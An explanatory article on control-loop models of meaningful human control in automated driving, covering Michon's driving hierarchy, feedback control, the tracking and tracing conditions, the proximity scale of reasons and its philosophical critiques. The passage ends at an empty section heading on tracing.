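# Control-loop models of meaningful human control in automated driving

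## What are the driving hierarchy, the feedback loop and meaningful human control?

Control-loop models of meaningful human control are attempts to describe how people can stay in charge of an automated driving system, and answerable for what it does, even when nobody is steering. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does some or all of a car's driving. Philosophers and engineers around Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands did most of the work on these models. They drew on a division of driving into levels from traffic psychology, the feedback loop from control engineering, and an account from moral philosophy of the control a person must have over a machine to be fairly held responsible for its behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, combined the psychology and the philosophy for what they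 call dual-mode vehicles, cars that either the driver or the automation can drive.

### Michon's three levels

The Dutch psychologist John Michon published his hierarchy of driving tasks in 1971 and returned to it in 1985. *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations* (Schaap, 2012) lists the subtasks at each level. Suppose a woman has a hospital appointment across town. At the strategic level, she decides to drive instead of taking the tram, chooses the ring road over the city centre, and works out when she has to arrive. Her general aims for the trip, such as hurrying or enjoying the ride, also belong to this level. At the tactical level, which Michon also called manoeuvring, she carries out the plan among other road users by overtaking a lorry, keeping her distance from the van in front and taking the exit. At the operational level, she steers, brakes, accelerates and works the clutch.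 Michon also called this lowest level "control", but the word has a broader meaning for automated cars, which a person might control without touching them.

The levels of control operate on different timescales. *What Drives Distraction?* (Lee, Regan and Young, 2008) puts operational control at milliseconds to seconds, tactical control at seconds to minutes, and strategic control at minutes to weeks. Its table, however, stops at days for strategic control. The longer figure makes sense if strategy includes travel habits, such as driving to work every morning, as well as the route for one day.

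Higher levels constrain lower ones. In Schaap's example of a junction, the choice of route determines which way the driver turns, the turn affects her lane and speed, and these determine the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the accelerator. Higher levels still leave many details to the lower ones. The plan to reach the hospital requires a right turn somewhere, but it does not specify how far to turn the wheel on a wet road behind a cyclist.

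Lower levels can also influence higher ones. If roadworks block the turn, the driver has to choose another route, and if the car skids, she forgets about the route until the car is under control again. Based on Michon's model, Schaap expected such cases, but she knew of little research on them. She also pointed out that each level has its own feedback, since drivers keep adjusting to cues from the road. But the mechanisms by which one level controls another remain unspecified, and this gap matters for everything built on the hierarchy.

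SAE International, an engineering association, has since published J3016, a standard that classifies driving automation. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) explains that the 2018 edition covers the hierarchy's operational and tactical functions but leaves out strategic ones, such as deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route. J3016 calls the functions it covers the dynamic driving task. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how much of that task the automation performs, and two of them matter most for questions of control.

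At Level 2, the system handles both steering and speed for a sustained period within limited conditions, while the driver supervises and does the rest of the driving. At Level 4, the system performs all the tactical and operational tasks within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, and nobody has to respond to a request to take over. If it reaches the edge of that domain, it must be able to bring the car to a state of minimal risk by itself. On the ring road, a Level 2 system would hold the lane and the speed while the woman watched the traffic. With a Level 4 system, she could read a book, as long as the whole trip lay inside the domain.

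In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems at Levels 3 to 5 likewise perform the complete dynamic driving task. A reseller's catalogue lists a newer edition, dated 20 September 2026, which still covers systems that perform part or all of that task on a sustained basis.

### The feedback loop

Ordinary cruise control has all the parts of a feedback loop. The driver sets a speed of 100 km/h, which is the reference. A sensor measures the car's speed. The controller, a small piece of software, subtracts the measured speed from the reference to get the error, then adjusts the throttle. The engine and the car, which together are the controlled system, speed up or slow down. The sensor measures the new speed and the cycle starts again.

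A hill shows why the loop is useful. The slope is a disturbance, an influence from outside that pushes the speed away from the reference. Say the car slows to 97 km/h. With r for the reference and y for the measured speed, the error is

e = r − y = 100 − 97 = 3 km/h.

The simplest controller adds throttle in proportion to the error, u = K·e, where u is the extra throttle and K is a fixed number called the gain. It needs no information about the hill, because the loss of speed triggers the correction. With a small gain, the car recovers slowly. With a very large gain, the speed can overshoot and swing back and forth, especially if the measurement arrives late. On a long climb, this controller also settles slightly below 100, because it adds throttle only while there is an error. Practical designs therefore also add up the error over time and keep opening the throttle until the error is gone.

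Reference tracking is the engineering term for an output following its reference closely. Close tracking does not mean that 100 km/h was a sensible speed, which is for whoever set it to judge.

Human drivers also use feedback control. Lee and colleagues note that it depends on prompt, precise information about the error and on a driver who reacts quickly compared with the thing being controlled, but feedback in driving is often late and noisy. Drivers compensate with feedforward control, acting on what they expect to happen before any error appears. They react about 750 milliseconds faster to events they expect, but their understanding of the situation has to be correct. Lee and colleagues also describe adaptive control, in which the driver removes the error by changing the goal. For example, a driver who is busy with a music player may tolerate drifting a little in the lane. Since changing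 the goal can reduce the error, there is good reason to ask who can change the reference in any control loop.

In many machines, another loop sets the reference. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car in front and compares it with a desired distance. When the gap is too short, this outer loop lowers the reference speed. Only the inner loop, the cruise control described above, operates the throttle and brake. To work well, the inner loop has to be faster than the outer one, because otherwise the outer loop would change the reference speed again before the car had settled at the previous one.

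Michon's hierarchy can be read as a stack of feedback loops, in which the trip plan sets references for manoeuvres and the manoeuvres set references for the hands and feet. This is an interpretation, because Michon did not specify the mechanism. Lee and colleagues come close to it when they write that control over longer periods specifies the goals for control over shorter ones, while problems at shorter time scales disturb control at longer ones.

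Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, had already described driving as nested loops, in a project at Saab Automobile. Michon had remarked that a full model should let control switch from one level to another at the right moments. They objected that this seemed to imply that control sits on one level at a time, although a driver can hold her lane, overtake, and worry about the fuel gauge and the time all at once. Their model has four loops running together. Targeting sets the destination. Monitoring watches the traffic, the signs and the state of the car, and produces plans over ten minutes or more. Regulating chooses target speeds and positions, over a second to a minute. Tracking, in the engineer's sense of reference tracking, is the innermost loop and makes corrections in less than a second to hold those values. Goals pass inwards and feedback usually passes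 outwards, so a new arrival time can lead to riskier overtaking, and a safety system that suddenly brakes can upset the manoeuvre in progress.

In this model, Hollnagel and colleagues class targeting, where the traveller's purpose comes in, as open-loop because people do it mostly before setting off. Afterwards they check their progress only loosely, perhaps when they pass a landmark or begin to feel uneasy about where they are. The model also treats driver and car as one unit, the "joint driver-vehicle system", which is in control if unexpected conditions do not arise or if it can avoid their unwanted outcomes. This definition is practical for someone evaluating a new braking aid, but it leaves open whether the person or the software kept the car out of trouble.

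### Meaningful human control

The philosophical idea of meaningful human control started with autonomous weapon systems, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that robots could make the distinctions the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians, and many thought it wrong in principle to leave a life-or-death decision to a machine. They also feared a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for what an automated system did. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, responded with the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms" should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required.

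In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sought to supply the missing theory. They argued that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control, since that person may only press a button when a light comes on. They drew on the philosophy of free will, particularly John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's notion of guidance control, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help on the street but cannot make himself go out has a mechanism that fails to respond to a reason he fully accepts. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and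 so derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition is **tracking**. A system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of software and equipment lie between the person and the effect. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the truth if you would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies but turned out to rely on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant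 facts in the world and the reasons of the relevant people. It does not have to do so perfectly, and in practice somebody may have to set a threshold of reliability.

Tracking reasons differs from reference tracking, and the two philosophers warn in a footnote that their use of "tracking" does not exactly match the one in transport. For example, a cruise control may hold exactly 50 km/h past a school gate as the children come out. Its reference tracking is perfect, but considered apart from the driver, the system does not track reasons, because the children's presence would make no difference to the speed.

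The definition requires only that the reasons a system tracks be human. They may be those of designers, programmers or legislators, so a system can satisfy the condition without following its operator in every circumstance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the choice of whose reasons count to be made case by case, and accept that people will disagree about it on moral grounds. They also accept that the reasons may be bad, so meaningful human control does not guarantee that a system will behave well. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is culpable because it does.

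The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, (a) what the system can do and what effects it may have, and (b) that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects. Philosophers usually explain tracing with a drunk driver. He is too impaired to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with many people and a machine. A pilot ought to check that the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do, but he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to do so, and if one of them failed in their duty, the responsibility may trace back to that person.

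The tracing condition requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how a dual-mode car can fail to meet it. The manufacturer knows the limits of the technology, and perhaps those of human attention, but shifts responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver knows she is responsible but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over in time. Tracing is meant to ensure that someone in the chain is able and motivated to prevent a crash, as well as to identify who is to blame after one.

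### The passenger who names a destination

In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's paraphrase of the notion of control in Michon's hierarchy, a system is under an agent's control to the extent that its behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Any one of these levels is enough. If the woman with the hospital appointment takes a Level 4 taxi, names the hospital and is driven there, the car has responded to her plan. By this definition she was in control of it, even if she slept the whole way and has no idea how it decides when to brake for a pedestrian.

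The software passes the same test. The paraphrase doesn't require the agent to be human, so the program is in operational control as long as the car's movements correspond to the program's operations. It may even have strategic control. According to a passage in J3016 that Fernández Llorca quotes, some advanced systems may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, in accordance with purposes the user has defined.

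Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a "lowly demanding" notion of control and see two dangers in it. It can put safety at risk by making people seem in charge when their control is very loose, because their general plans pass through processes they neither understand nor control. It also blurs the difference between human and artificial controllers, even though only humans can bear responsibility for a mistake.

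The complaint is slightly unfair to Michon. He was listing what a driver has to do, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves grant that it is unclear how far his levels amount to a general notion of control. The complaint does count against anyone who uses the hierarchy to test who controls an automated car. It applies equally to the joint driver-vehicle system of Hollnagel and colleagues, which does not address that question. J3016 cannot settle the question either, because SAE International (2021) intended the document to be descriptive, not normative. When Fernández Llorca adds responsibilities to the levels, he makes the Level 4 user a passenger who is responsible for strategic tasks but for none of the driving.

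Suppose the taxi hits a cyclist on the way to the hospital. By the test drawn from Michon, the passenger was in control, but hardly anyone would hold her responsible for the collision. The software was also in control, but it cannot be responsible for anything. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore asked which human reasons the car should respond to, and ordered those reasons on a proximity scale by how closely they bear on what the car does.

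## How are human reasons ordered by their distance from what the vehicle does?

When a car steers right to leave the motorway, there may be several good explanations. The driver wanted to take the exit, get home, have an early night and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give this example, and their proximity scale orders such reasons from proximal, which are close to what the vehicle does, to distal, which are further away. They took most of the scale's parts from the philosophy of action, which studies what it means to do something for a reason.

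### The sources of the scale

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguished three forms of intention. Someone can intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet, open a door intentionally, or enter a flat with the further intention of stealing something. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who supply these examples, read the three forms as different distances between intention and action, since an intention can come before an action, accompany it or coincide with it.

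Anscombe also showed how to put one person's intentions in order. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill the water supply of a house, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer he gives to "Why?" is both a new description of what he is doing and the intention behind the previous description. The questions eventually end because people do some things for their own sake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) observes.

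Anscombe stressed that this order shows how the man's reasons fit together, not what goes on in his mind. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio report this view but then order reasons by how closely each one influences a system's behaviour, which is a causal ordering. An engineer needs the causal version, because a car cannot respond to a reason that makes no difference to its controls, software or design. But the idea that influence follows the same order as explanation goes beyond Anscombe's account and needs its own defence.

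*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) makes plans central to its account of intention. It distinguishes present-directed intentions, such as to start the car now, from future-directed ones, such as to start it later today. Alfred Mele later called these proximal and distal intentions, the terms used in the scale. Future-directed intentions usually belong to larger plans, which help people coordinate what they do at different times and with one another. Plans can do this only if they are consistent. A person who knows she has time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational for her to intend to do both.

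The furthest part of the scale, rules and norms, comes from Joseph Raz. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio read him as treating rules and norms as reasons for action because they organise people's more immediate intentions, much as plans do. Many people can share a norm, so this part of the scale is not limited to a single driver.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also appeal to what Donald Davidson called the accordion effect, by which they mean that people can explain the same action by a narrow or a wide set of reasons, as if squeezing or stretching an accordion. Joel Feinberg coined the term, which originally concerned consequences. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) retells his example. Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, so we can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. Paul's death belongs in the widest description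 of what Peter did, but it may have had nothing to do with why Peter opened the door. Similarly, a collision may happen on a car journey without being anyone's reason for the journey. The scale therefore depends on Anscombe's chain of reasons, and the accordion is only a loose comparison.

### Time, simplicity and the people who hold the reasons

Michon's levels fit onto the scale easily. Operational tasks, such as braking, correspond to proximal intentions, and strategic tasks correspond to distal ones. Michon has three levels where the philosophers have two kinds of intention, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that both divide up a continuous space, and that people can draw as many divisions as they need. Michon's hierarchy ends with the driver's plans. The scale continues to norms and values, which may come from people who have never been in the car. For the woman driving to her hospital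 appointment, the order would look like this:

| Distance from the vehicle's behaviour | Example | Michon's level | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | Brake now | Operational | Driver |
| Close | Overtake the lorry | Tactical | Driver |
| Further | Reach the hospital by ten | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Far | Keep to the speed limit | None | Government |
| Furthest | Protect everyone on the road | None | Society |

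The last column matters because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to use the scale to work out who controls a vehicle and to what extent. Governments express their reasons through laws, which limit what drivers can plan, and road designers express theirs through signs and traffic lights. Companies and societies can hold reasons too, so several parties may have some control over the same car. People can also hold a distal reason without any of the proximal ones involved in carrying it out. For example, a train passenger who wants to be home by six usually has no view about when the train should brake.

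How proximal a reason is depends on its timing and its simplicity. More proximal reasons usually come closer in time to the behaviour they explain, and they are simpler. The plan to drive home breaks down into intentions to take particular roads, and each of those into intentions to brake, steer and accelerate, while the intention to steer right does not normally break down further. Complex reasons affect the vehicle only through simpler ones. The scale has no unit and shows only how proximal reasons are relative to each other.

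Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this last point with a vehicle on Mars. Someone on Earth intends to steer it away from a crater, and the vehicle responds perfectly, but about 14 minutes later. If she had also decided a day earlier to send it to a particular hill, that decision would come 24 hours and 14 minutes before the turn, and the intention to steer 14 minutes before it. The intention to steer would still be the more proximal, so a fixed delay doesn't change their order, although it can ruin a feedback loop.

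A reason's place on the scale is less clear when time and simplicity conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the scale a two-dimensional space, but a car that has to give one reason priority needs a single order. The rule that drivers must stop at a red light, for example, seems proximal because it is about as simple as the intention to brake and applies at this moment, but its age and generality as a law suggest that it is distal. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, noted that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly. In practice they seem to order reasons by generality, placing laws far from the vehicle even when those laws require something simple.

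### Two rules and two drivers

To show how an engineer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a simple algorithm for a highly automated car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

They test it on two invented drivers. One, Lucy, is driving home on a winter night in dense fog. She dislikes technology, so she steers her expensive car herself, which the car allows. Near a dark alley, a warning beeps, the engine cuts out and the car swerves gently around a smoking wreck she has not seen. She slows down and stops in a safe place to look.

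Until the wreck, Lucy's steering does not conflict with any of her more distal reasons, so the car follows it. The car could have followed her general plan to get home and driven itself, but the second rule favours the more proximal reason, her wish to steer. At the wreck, driving straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the first rule excludes it and the car swerves. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that the car might have been safer driving itself all along. This would justify taking the wheel from her only if someone had a more distal reason against manual driving, such as a government that had banned it as unsafe.

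John lives near Lucy, and his car is driving him home around the same time. The car beeps and goes slowly around the crash site. John knows he has a duty to stop and help but does not feel like it. When the car starts to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but the wheel comes loose in his hands and the pedals stop working. The car parks with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, while a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help.

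The algorithm compares three reasons. Pressing the accelerator is closest to what the car does, John's plan to go home is further away, and the legal duty to rescue is furthest. Pressing the accelerator fits his plan perfectly, but both conflict with the duty, so the first rule excludes them and the car follows the duty instead.

If the more proximal reason always took priority, Lucy's car would continue straight into the wreck, because she is steering straight. John's car would speed up and take him home, leaving someone else to help any victims. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that their algorithm seems to favour safety and the rules of society over individual freedom, and that other algorithms could give users more control by putting some proximal reasons first.

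Many people would want a car that saves Lucy but lets John decide for himself, perhaps after calling an ambulance. Always giving priority to distal reasons would save Lucy but force John to stop, and always giving priority to proximal reasons would let John decide but let Lucy crash. A designer who wants both outcomes therefore has to consider whose distal reason is at stake. Lucy's steering conflicts with her own plan, while John's conflicts with a duty that the law imposes on him.

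Bratman's demand for consistency helps explain the difference. Lucy cannot rationally intend both to get home safely and to drive into a wreck, so when the car swerves, it carries out a plan she already has. John's intentions are selfish but consistent. The case for stopping him must rest on the moral or legal force of the duty to rescue, and the duty's position on the scale does not show how strong that force is. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept much of this. They say they are not campaigning for cars that make drivers rescue people, and that reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

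The algorithm also has a logical gap. Suppose a driver plans to be home by six, which she can now manage only by speeding, and then decides to pull into a lay-by to rest. Her plan conflicts with the speed limit, so the car should not follow it. But resting conflicts with her plan, which is more distal, so on a literal reading the car should not let her rest either, even though it has already rejected the plan. A designer could fix this by starting with the most distal reason and working inwards, dropping each reason that conflicts with one already kept. The car would then keep the speed limit, drop the plan and let her rest. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not describe such a procedure, and they present the algorithm only as an example.

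They do answer the objection that no car will soon be able to recognise people's reasons and notice when they conflict. Bratman's example shows how hard this would be. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. Bratman concludes that the man does not intend to hit both, since intending that would be irrational and his strategy is sensible. A machine that inferred his intentions from his hand movements would wrongly detect a conflict between them.

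Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the system that must respond to reasons includes people and roads as well as the car's software. Designers can build responses to reasons into the technology, and people in the system can supply the understanding that the software lacks. This is a good answer in Lucy's case, because her engineers can safely assume that drivers do not want to hit wrecks, so the car only has to detect the wreck. It is weaker in John's case, because his duty to stop may depend on whether anyone is hurt and whether help has already arrived.

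### Should a car follow what people want or what they have good reason to do?

Veluwenkamp thinks the scale orders the wrong things, because the intentions, plans, goals and norms on it are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong about whether steering right will take her off the motorway, which is a proximal matter, or about whether it will help her career, which is a distal one.

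Veluwenkamp argues that an automated system should track normative reasons. He starts from the theories of moral responsibility behind the tracking condition, which explain why a drug addict may lack control over what she does. She has motivating reasons, including an irresistible craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If meaningful human control is appealing because of these theories, he says, it should require a response to the same kind of reasons. He still finds the scale useful, provided that it orders proximal and distal normative reasons.

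His distinction applies to Lucy's case. She steers straight on because she believes that the road is clear, but the wreck is a fact that counts in favour of swerving. A car that tracked normative reasons would swerve because of the wreck, without working out which of her intentions was more distal. John has the facts right and knows his duty. If that duty is a good reason to stop, it is a good reason for the car to stop, wherever it falls on the scale.

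*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the best counterexample. A gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Yet if a passenger wanted to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge, most people would be happy for the car to refuse. Kozlovski describes a proposal by Siebert and colleagues that designers handle such cases by setting explicit moral limits on what the car considers. For example, they could forbid it to drive on lawns except in an emergency, and program it not to judge passengers' destinations.

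Veluwenkamp could also reply that a person's choice about her own life is a fact that counts in favour of respecting it. The gambler's request would then give the car a normative reason to take him, even though the request is terrible. This reply preserves Veluwenkamp's account, but it also makes people's actual wishes relevant again, and someone still has to decide how much they count.

Veluwenkamp also objects to the idea that reasons belong to particular people. Some moral theories hold that normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. One example is classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to produce as much happiness as possible. If driving more slowly would prevent an injury, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to slow down. Knowing which reasons the car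 tracked would then not show whose reasons they were, and so could not show who was responsible.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters of meaningful human control could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then their account would conflict with many moral theories. They could focus on tracking motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they could no longer rely on the theories of responsibility that made the account attractive. He prefers the third option, which is to use tracking only to determine what the system should respond to and leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition. The scale would then still be useful as a design tool, but it would no longer show who is responsible.

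A simpler reply may be that people have different jobs, even if they all share the same moral reasons. A regulator can set a speed limit and a passenger can choose a destination, but neither can do the other's job. The last column of the table could list the people in a position to act on each reason, and a utilitarian could accept that. The list still wouldn't show who is to blame, since a person may be in a position to act without knowing that she needs to.

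### When the reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski's main objection applies even if the car can identify every relevant reason and whose it is. Raz thought that people usually have several reasonable options and no reason that makes one of them best. His example is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither has to be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, because then a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, and often it would not. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. He thinks it is common and that accounts of meaningful human control have overlooked it.

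Kozlovski suspects that the proximity scale hides the problem. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write of a reason's "proximity value", and if this is a numerical score, a computer could rank any two reasons. But Kozlovski doubts that a common unit always exists. He imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to have a program score each of these and calculate the ideal response, because several responses may be defensible and no calculation can show which is best.

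Part of this criticism fails because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not mean proximity to be an absolute value. They say it mainly shows how reasons stand in relation to each other. People can order reasons without a unit of measurement. For example, they can tell that "brake now" is closer to the car's behaviour than "get home safely" without deciding which is more important. But the two-rule algorithm uses this order to rank reasons by priority, and it cannot choose between two reasons that are equally distant. Suppose a passenger could reach the hospital by a fast, stressful ring road or by a slower, quieter road through a park. Both routes are legal and get her there in time, and her reasons for each are about equally proximal, so the algorithm cannot pick a route.

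Kozlovski outlines two ways of dealing with such cases and leaves the details to future research. The first is to treat the problem as vagueness and arbitrarily adopt a more precise standard. A designer might decide that the faster route counts as the better one. The second comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that when options are "on a par", neither better nor worse nor equal, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason for choosing it. This suits a car well when there is time to ask the passenger. If she says that she prefers the park, the car has a reason to go that way.

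A moving car cannot do nothing when the reasons do not settle what it should do, since staying in its lane is also a choice. Some writers propose that an AI system make no recommendation in such cases, which may work for a program that advises a doctor. But in the last second before a crash, nobody has time to ask the passenger whether the car should swerve or brake. Its designers have to choose a response in advance, and if the reasons for swerving and braking are on a par, the reasons alone will not explain why they chose one over the other.

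## Where do tracking and tracing sit in the control loop?

The proximity scale orders human reasons but does not explain how a person's reason affects the way a car moves. A feedback loop can explain this for a simple wish, such as driving at 100 km/h, and nested loops can extend the explanation to a whole journey. Suppose the woman with the hospital appointment is in the left-hand lane of the ring road and wants to take the next exit. Her car can steer, control its speed and change lanes while she supervises.

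### Four loops for one exit

| Loop | Reference | Who sets it | Who or what compares and acts | Measurements | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and law | Few injuries, orderly traffic | Society and government | Regulators, road authorities, car makers | Crashes, complaints, traffic counts | Months to years |
| Trip | Hospital by ten, by way of this exit | Driver | Driver, with the navigation software | Position on the route, expected arrival | Minutes or longer |
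| Manoeuvre | Right-hand lane before the exit starts | Driver, through the route she chose | Planning software, under her supervision | Gaps in traffic, distance to the exit | Seconds to minutes |
| Steering and speed | A path and a speed for the next few seconds | Planning software | Steering and speed controller | Position in the lane, speed | Milliseconds to seconds |

This table is a reconstruction that joins Michon's three levels to the far end of the proximity scale and fills in the parts of a feedback loop for each. The speeds of the three inner loops follow Lee and colleagues' figures for operational, tactical and strategic control. "Months to years" is a rough estimate of how long it takes to change a road or a law.

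The innermost loop works like the cruise control. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) has it in a more general form:

y_new = P(y, u),  e = r − y_new,  u = C(e).

P stands for how the car responds to the control input u. The controller C can be more elaborate than a fixed gain. For example, a car may have to move 3.5 metres to the right over five seconds. Halfway through, the reference is 1.75 metres. If the car has moved only 1.60 metres, the error is 15 centimetres and the controller steers a little further right. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) describes the same arrangement in a typical self-driving car, where planning software supplies the path and a feedback controller corrects the errors, which arise partly because the engineers' model of the vehicle is inaccurate.

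At 100 km/h, an exit 1,500 metres ahead is 54 seconds away. If a lorry fills the gap in the right-hand lane, the steering controller cannot solve the problem, because it only follows the path it receives. The planning software has to drop that path, slow the car and look for a space behind the lorry. If no space appears in time, the problem passes to the trip loop, and the woman takes the next exit and arrives a few minutes late. If many drivers swerve late at the same place and some of them crash, the road authority may lengthen the exit lane, perhaps a year later.

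In an ordinary nested arrangement, each loop sets the reference for the next one in, but the outermost loop fits this pattern less well than the others. A speed limit applies directly to the innermost loop, a ban on driving on the hard shoulder applies to manoeuvres, and neither sets the woman's destination. A limit of 100 is also a ceiling rather than a target, since a car doing 80 obeys it. Engineers call such a limit a constraint. Most laws therefore constrain all three inner loops at once, and only a few set a goal for the trip loop.

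### Tracking follows the path from reasons to behaviour

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, sorts the reasons a partly automated car should follow into moral reasons, such as respecting regulations, and reasons at each of Michon's three levels. These four groups match the rows of the table. Tracking therefore concerns the whole path from people's reasons, through the references, to what the car does, rather than a single place in the loop.

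Reference tracking covers only the last part of that path. Let R be the relevant reasons of everyone concerned and s the situation on the road. Drivers, designers and software together turn these into a reference, r = G(R, s), and the controller makes the output y follow r. (The symbols G and R are also a reconstruction.) Tracking in the philosophers' sense also depends on whether G produces the right r.

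Either part can fail without the other. On ice, the planning software may set the right path into the exit lane while the car slides past it. With an outdated map, the car may follow its path accurately but leave by an exit that no longer leads to the hospital. In both cases the woman's reasons fail to govern the car, but the controller's error signal registers only the slide.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe tracking as a system's ability to "co-vary" its behaviour with human patterns of reasoning. A good controller does something similar with its reference. When a driver turns the cruise control down from 100 to 90, the car slows. This resemblance makes the control loop a reasonable place to start. But success can hide a lack of co-variation, as it did with the image classifier that relied on snow.

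Suppose the software has learned that the woman leaves at this exit every weekday and now takes it by default. Today she does want to leave there, and the car stays within a few centimetres of its path. Testing whether it is tracking her reasons requires changing the facts one at a time: the hospital rings to cancel, so she wants to stay on the ring road; a broken-down van blocks the slip road; or the road authority has put up a sign closing the exit. If the car would still take the exit in every case, it was not tracking her reasons or anyone else's.

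Engineers put a great deal of emphasis on the robustness and stability of the closed loop, according to *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches*, so they care whether a controller still works when the car is heavier or the road more slippery than they assumed. But robustness tests normally take the reference as given. A test of reason tracking also has to vary the facts that ought to change the reference, such as whether an appointment has been cancelled.

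A cruise control has one reference speed, but several people may have views about how fast a car should approach an exit. Suppose the woman wants 110 km/h so that she arrives on time, the limit is 100, and the car's designers prefer 90 for changing lanes. One common method is to choose the speed with the smallest total of squared errors. If every reference has equal weight, this is the average, 100 km/h, which is within the limit. But if she wants 130, the average rises to almost 107, and the car breaks the limit only because she wants to go faster. Treating the limit as a constraint fixes this case, but the mathematics does not determine which reasons should be constraints and which should only have weights.

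Drivers may also set the same reference for reasons that deserve different treatment. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) was the earliest attempt to turn the theory into a description of vehicle control. It points out that a legal system might give more freedom to drivers rushing to an emergency room than to drivers rushing to work. If both request 110 km/h, the speed controller receives the same number from each, so some other part of the system has to apply any legal distinction between them.

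Calvert and Mecacci, a traffic engineer and a philosopher, also expect people's reasons to conflict almost always, so that no system can satisfy them all. They therefore treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already proposed something similar, using tracking and tracing as criteria for assessing a system rather than as the ideal conditions of the original theory. Engineers also tolerate a small leftover error, but they can report it in kilometres per hour, whereas reasons may lack a common unit, as Kozlovski suspected.

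Some reasons are hard to measure even on their own. According to *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception*, a system tracks a driver's wish for a smooth lane change only if she considers the change smooth. Two lane changes could follow their planned paths equally well even if one was rough enough to spill her coffee. Engineers could add a limit on sideways acceleration, but the driver would still judge whether the limit was right.

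Software that learns from data makes this problem worse. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, note that engineers usually give such software a narrow technical objective, such as a minimum accuracy in detecting objects. The software can meet this objective while the car behaves in a way hardly anyone would want. Their examples are cars that misidentified a crossing lorry or the entrance to a tunnel. They recommend connecting the car's separate systems to a built-in check against a basic set of human reasons. In the terms used above, this would check r as well as the difference between r and y.

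### Tracing is a requirement on people

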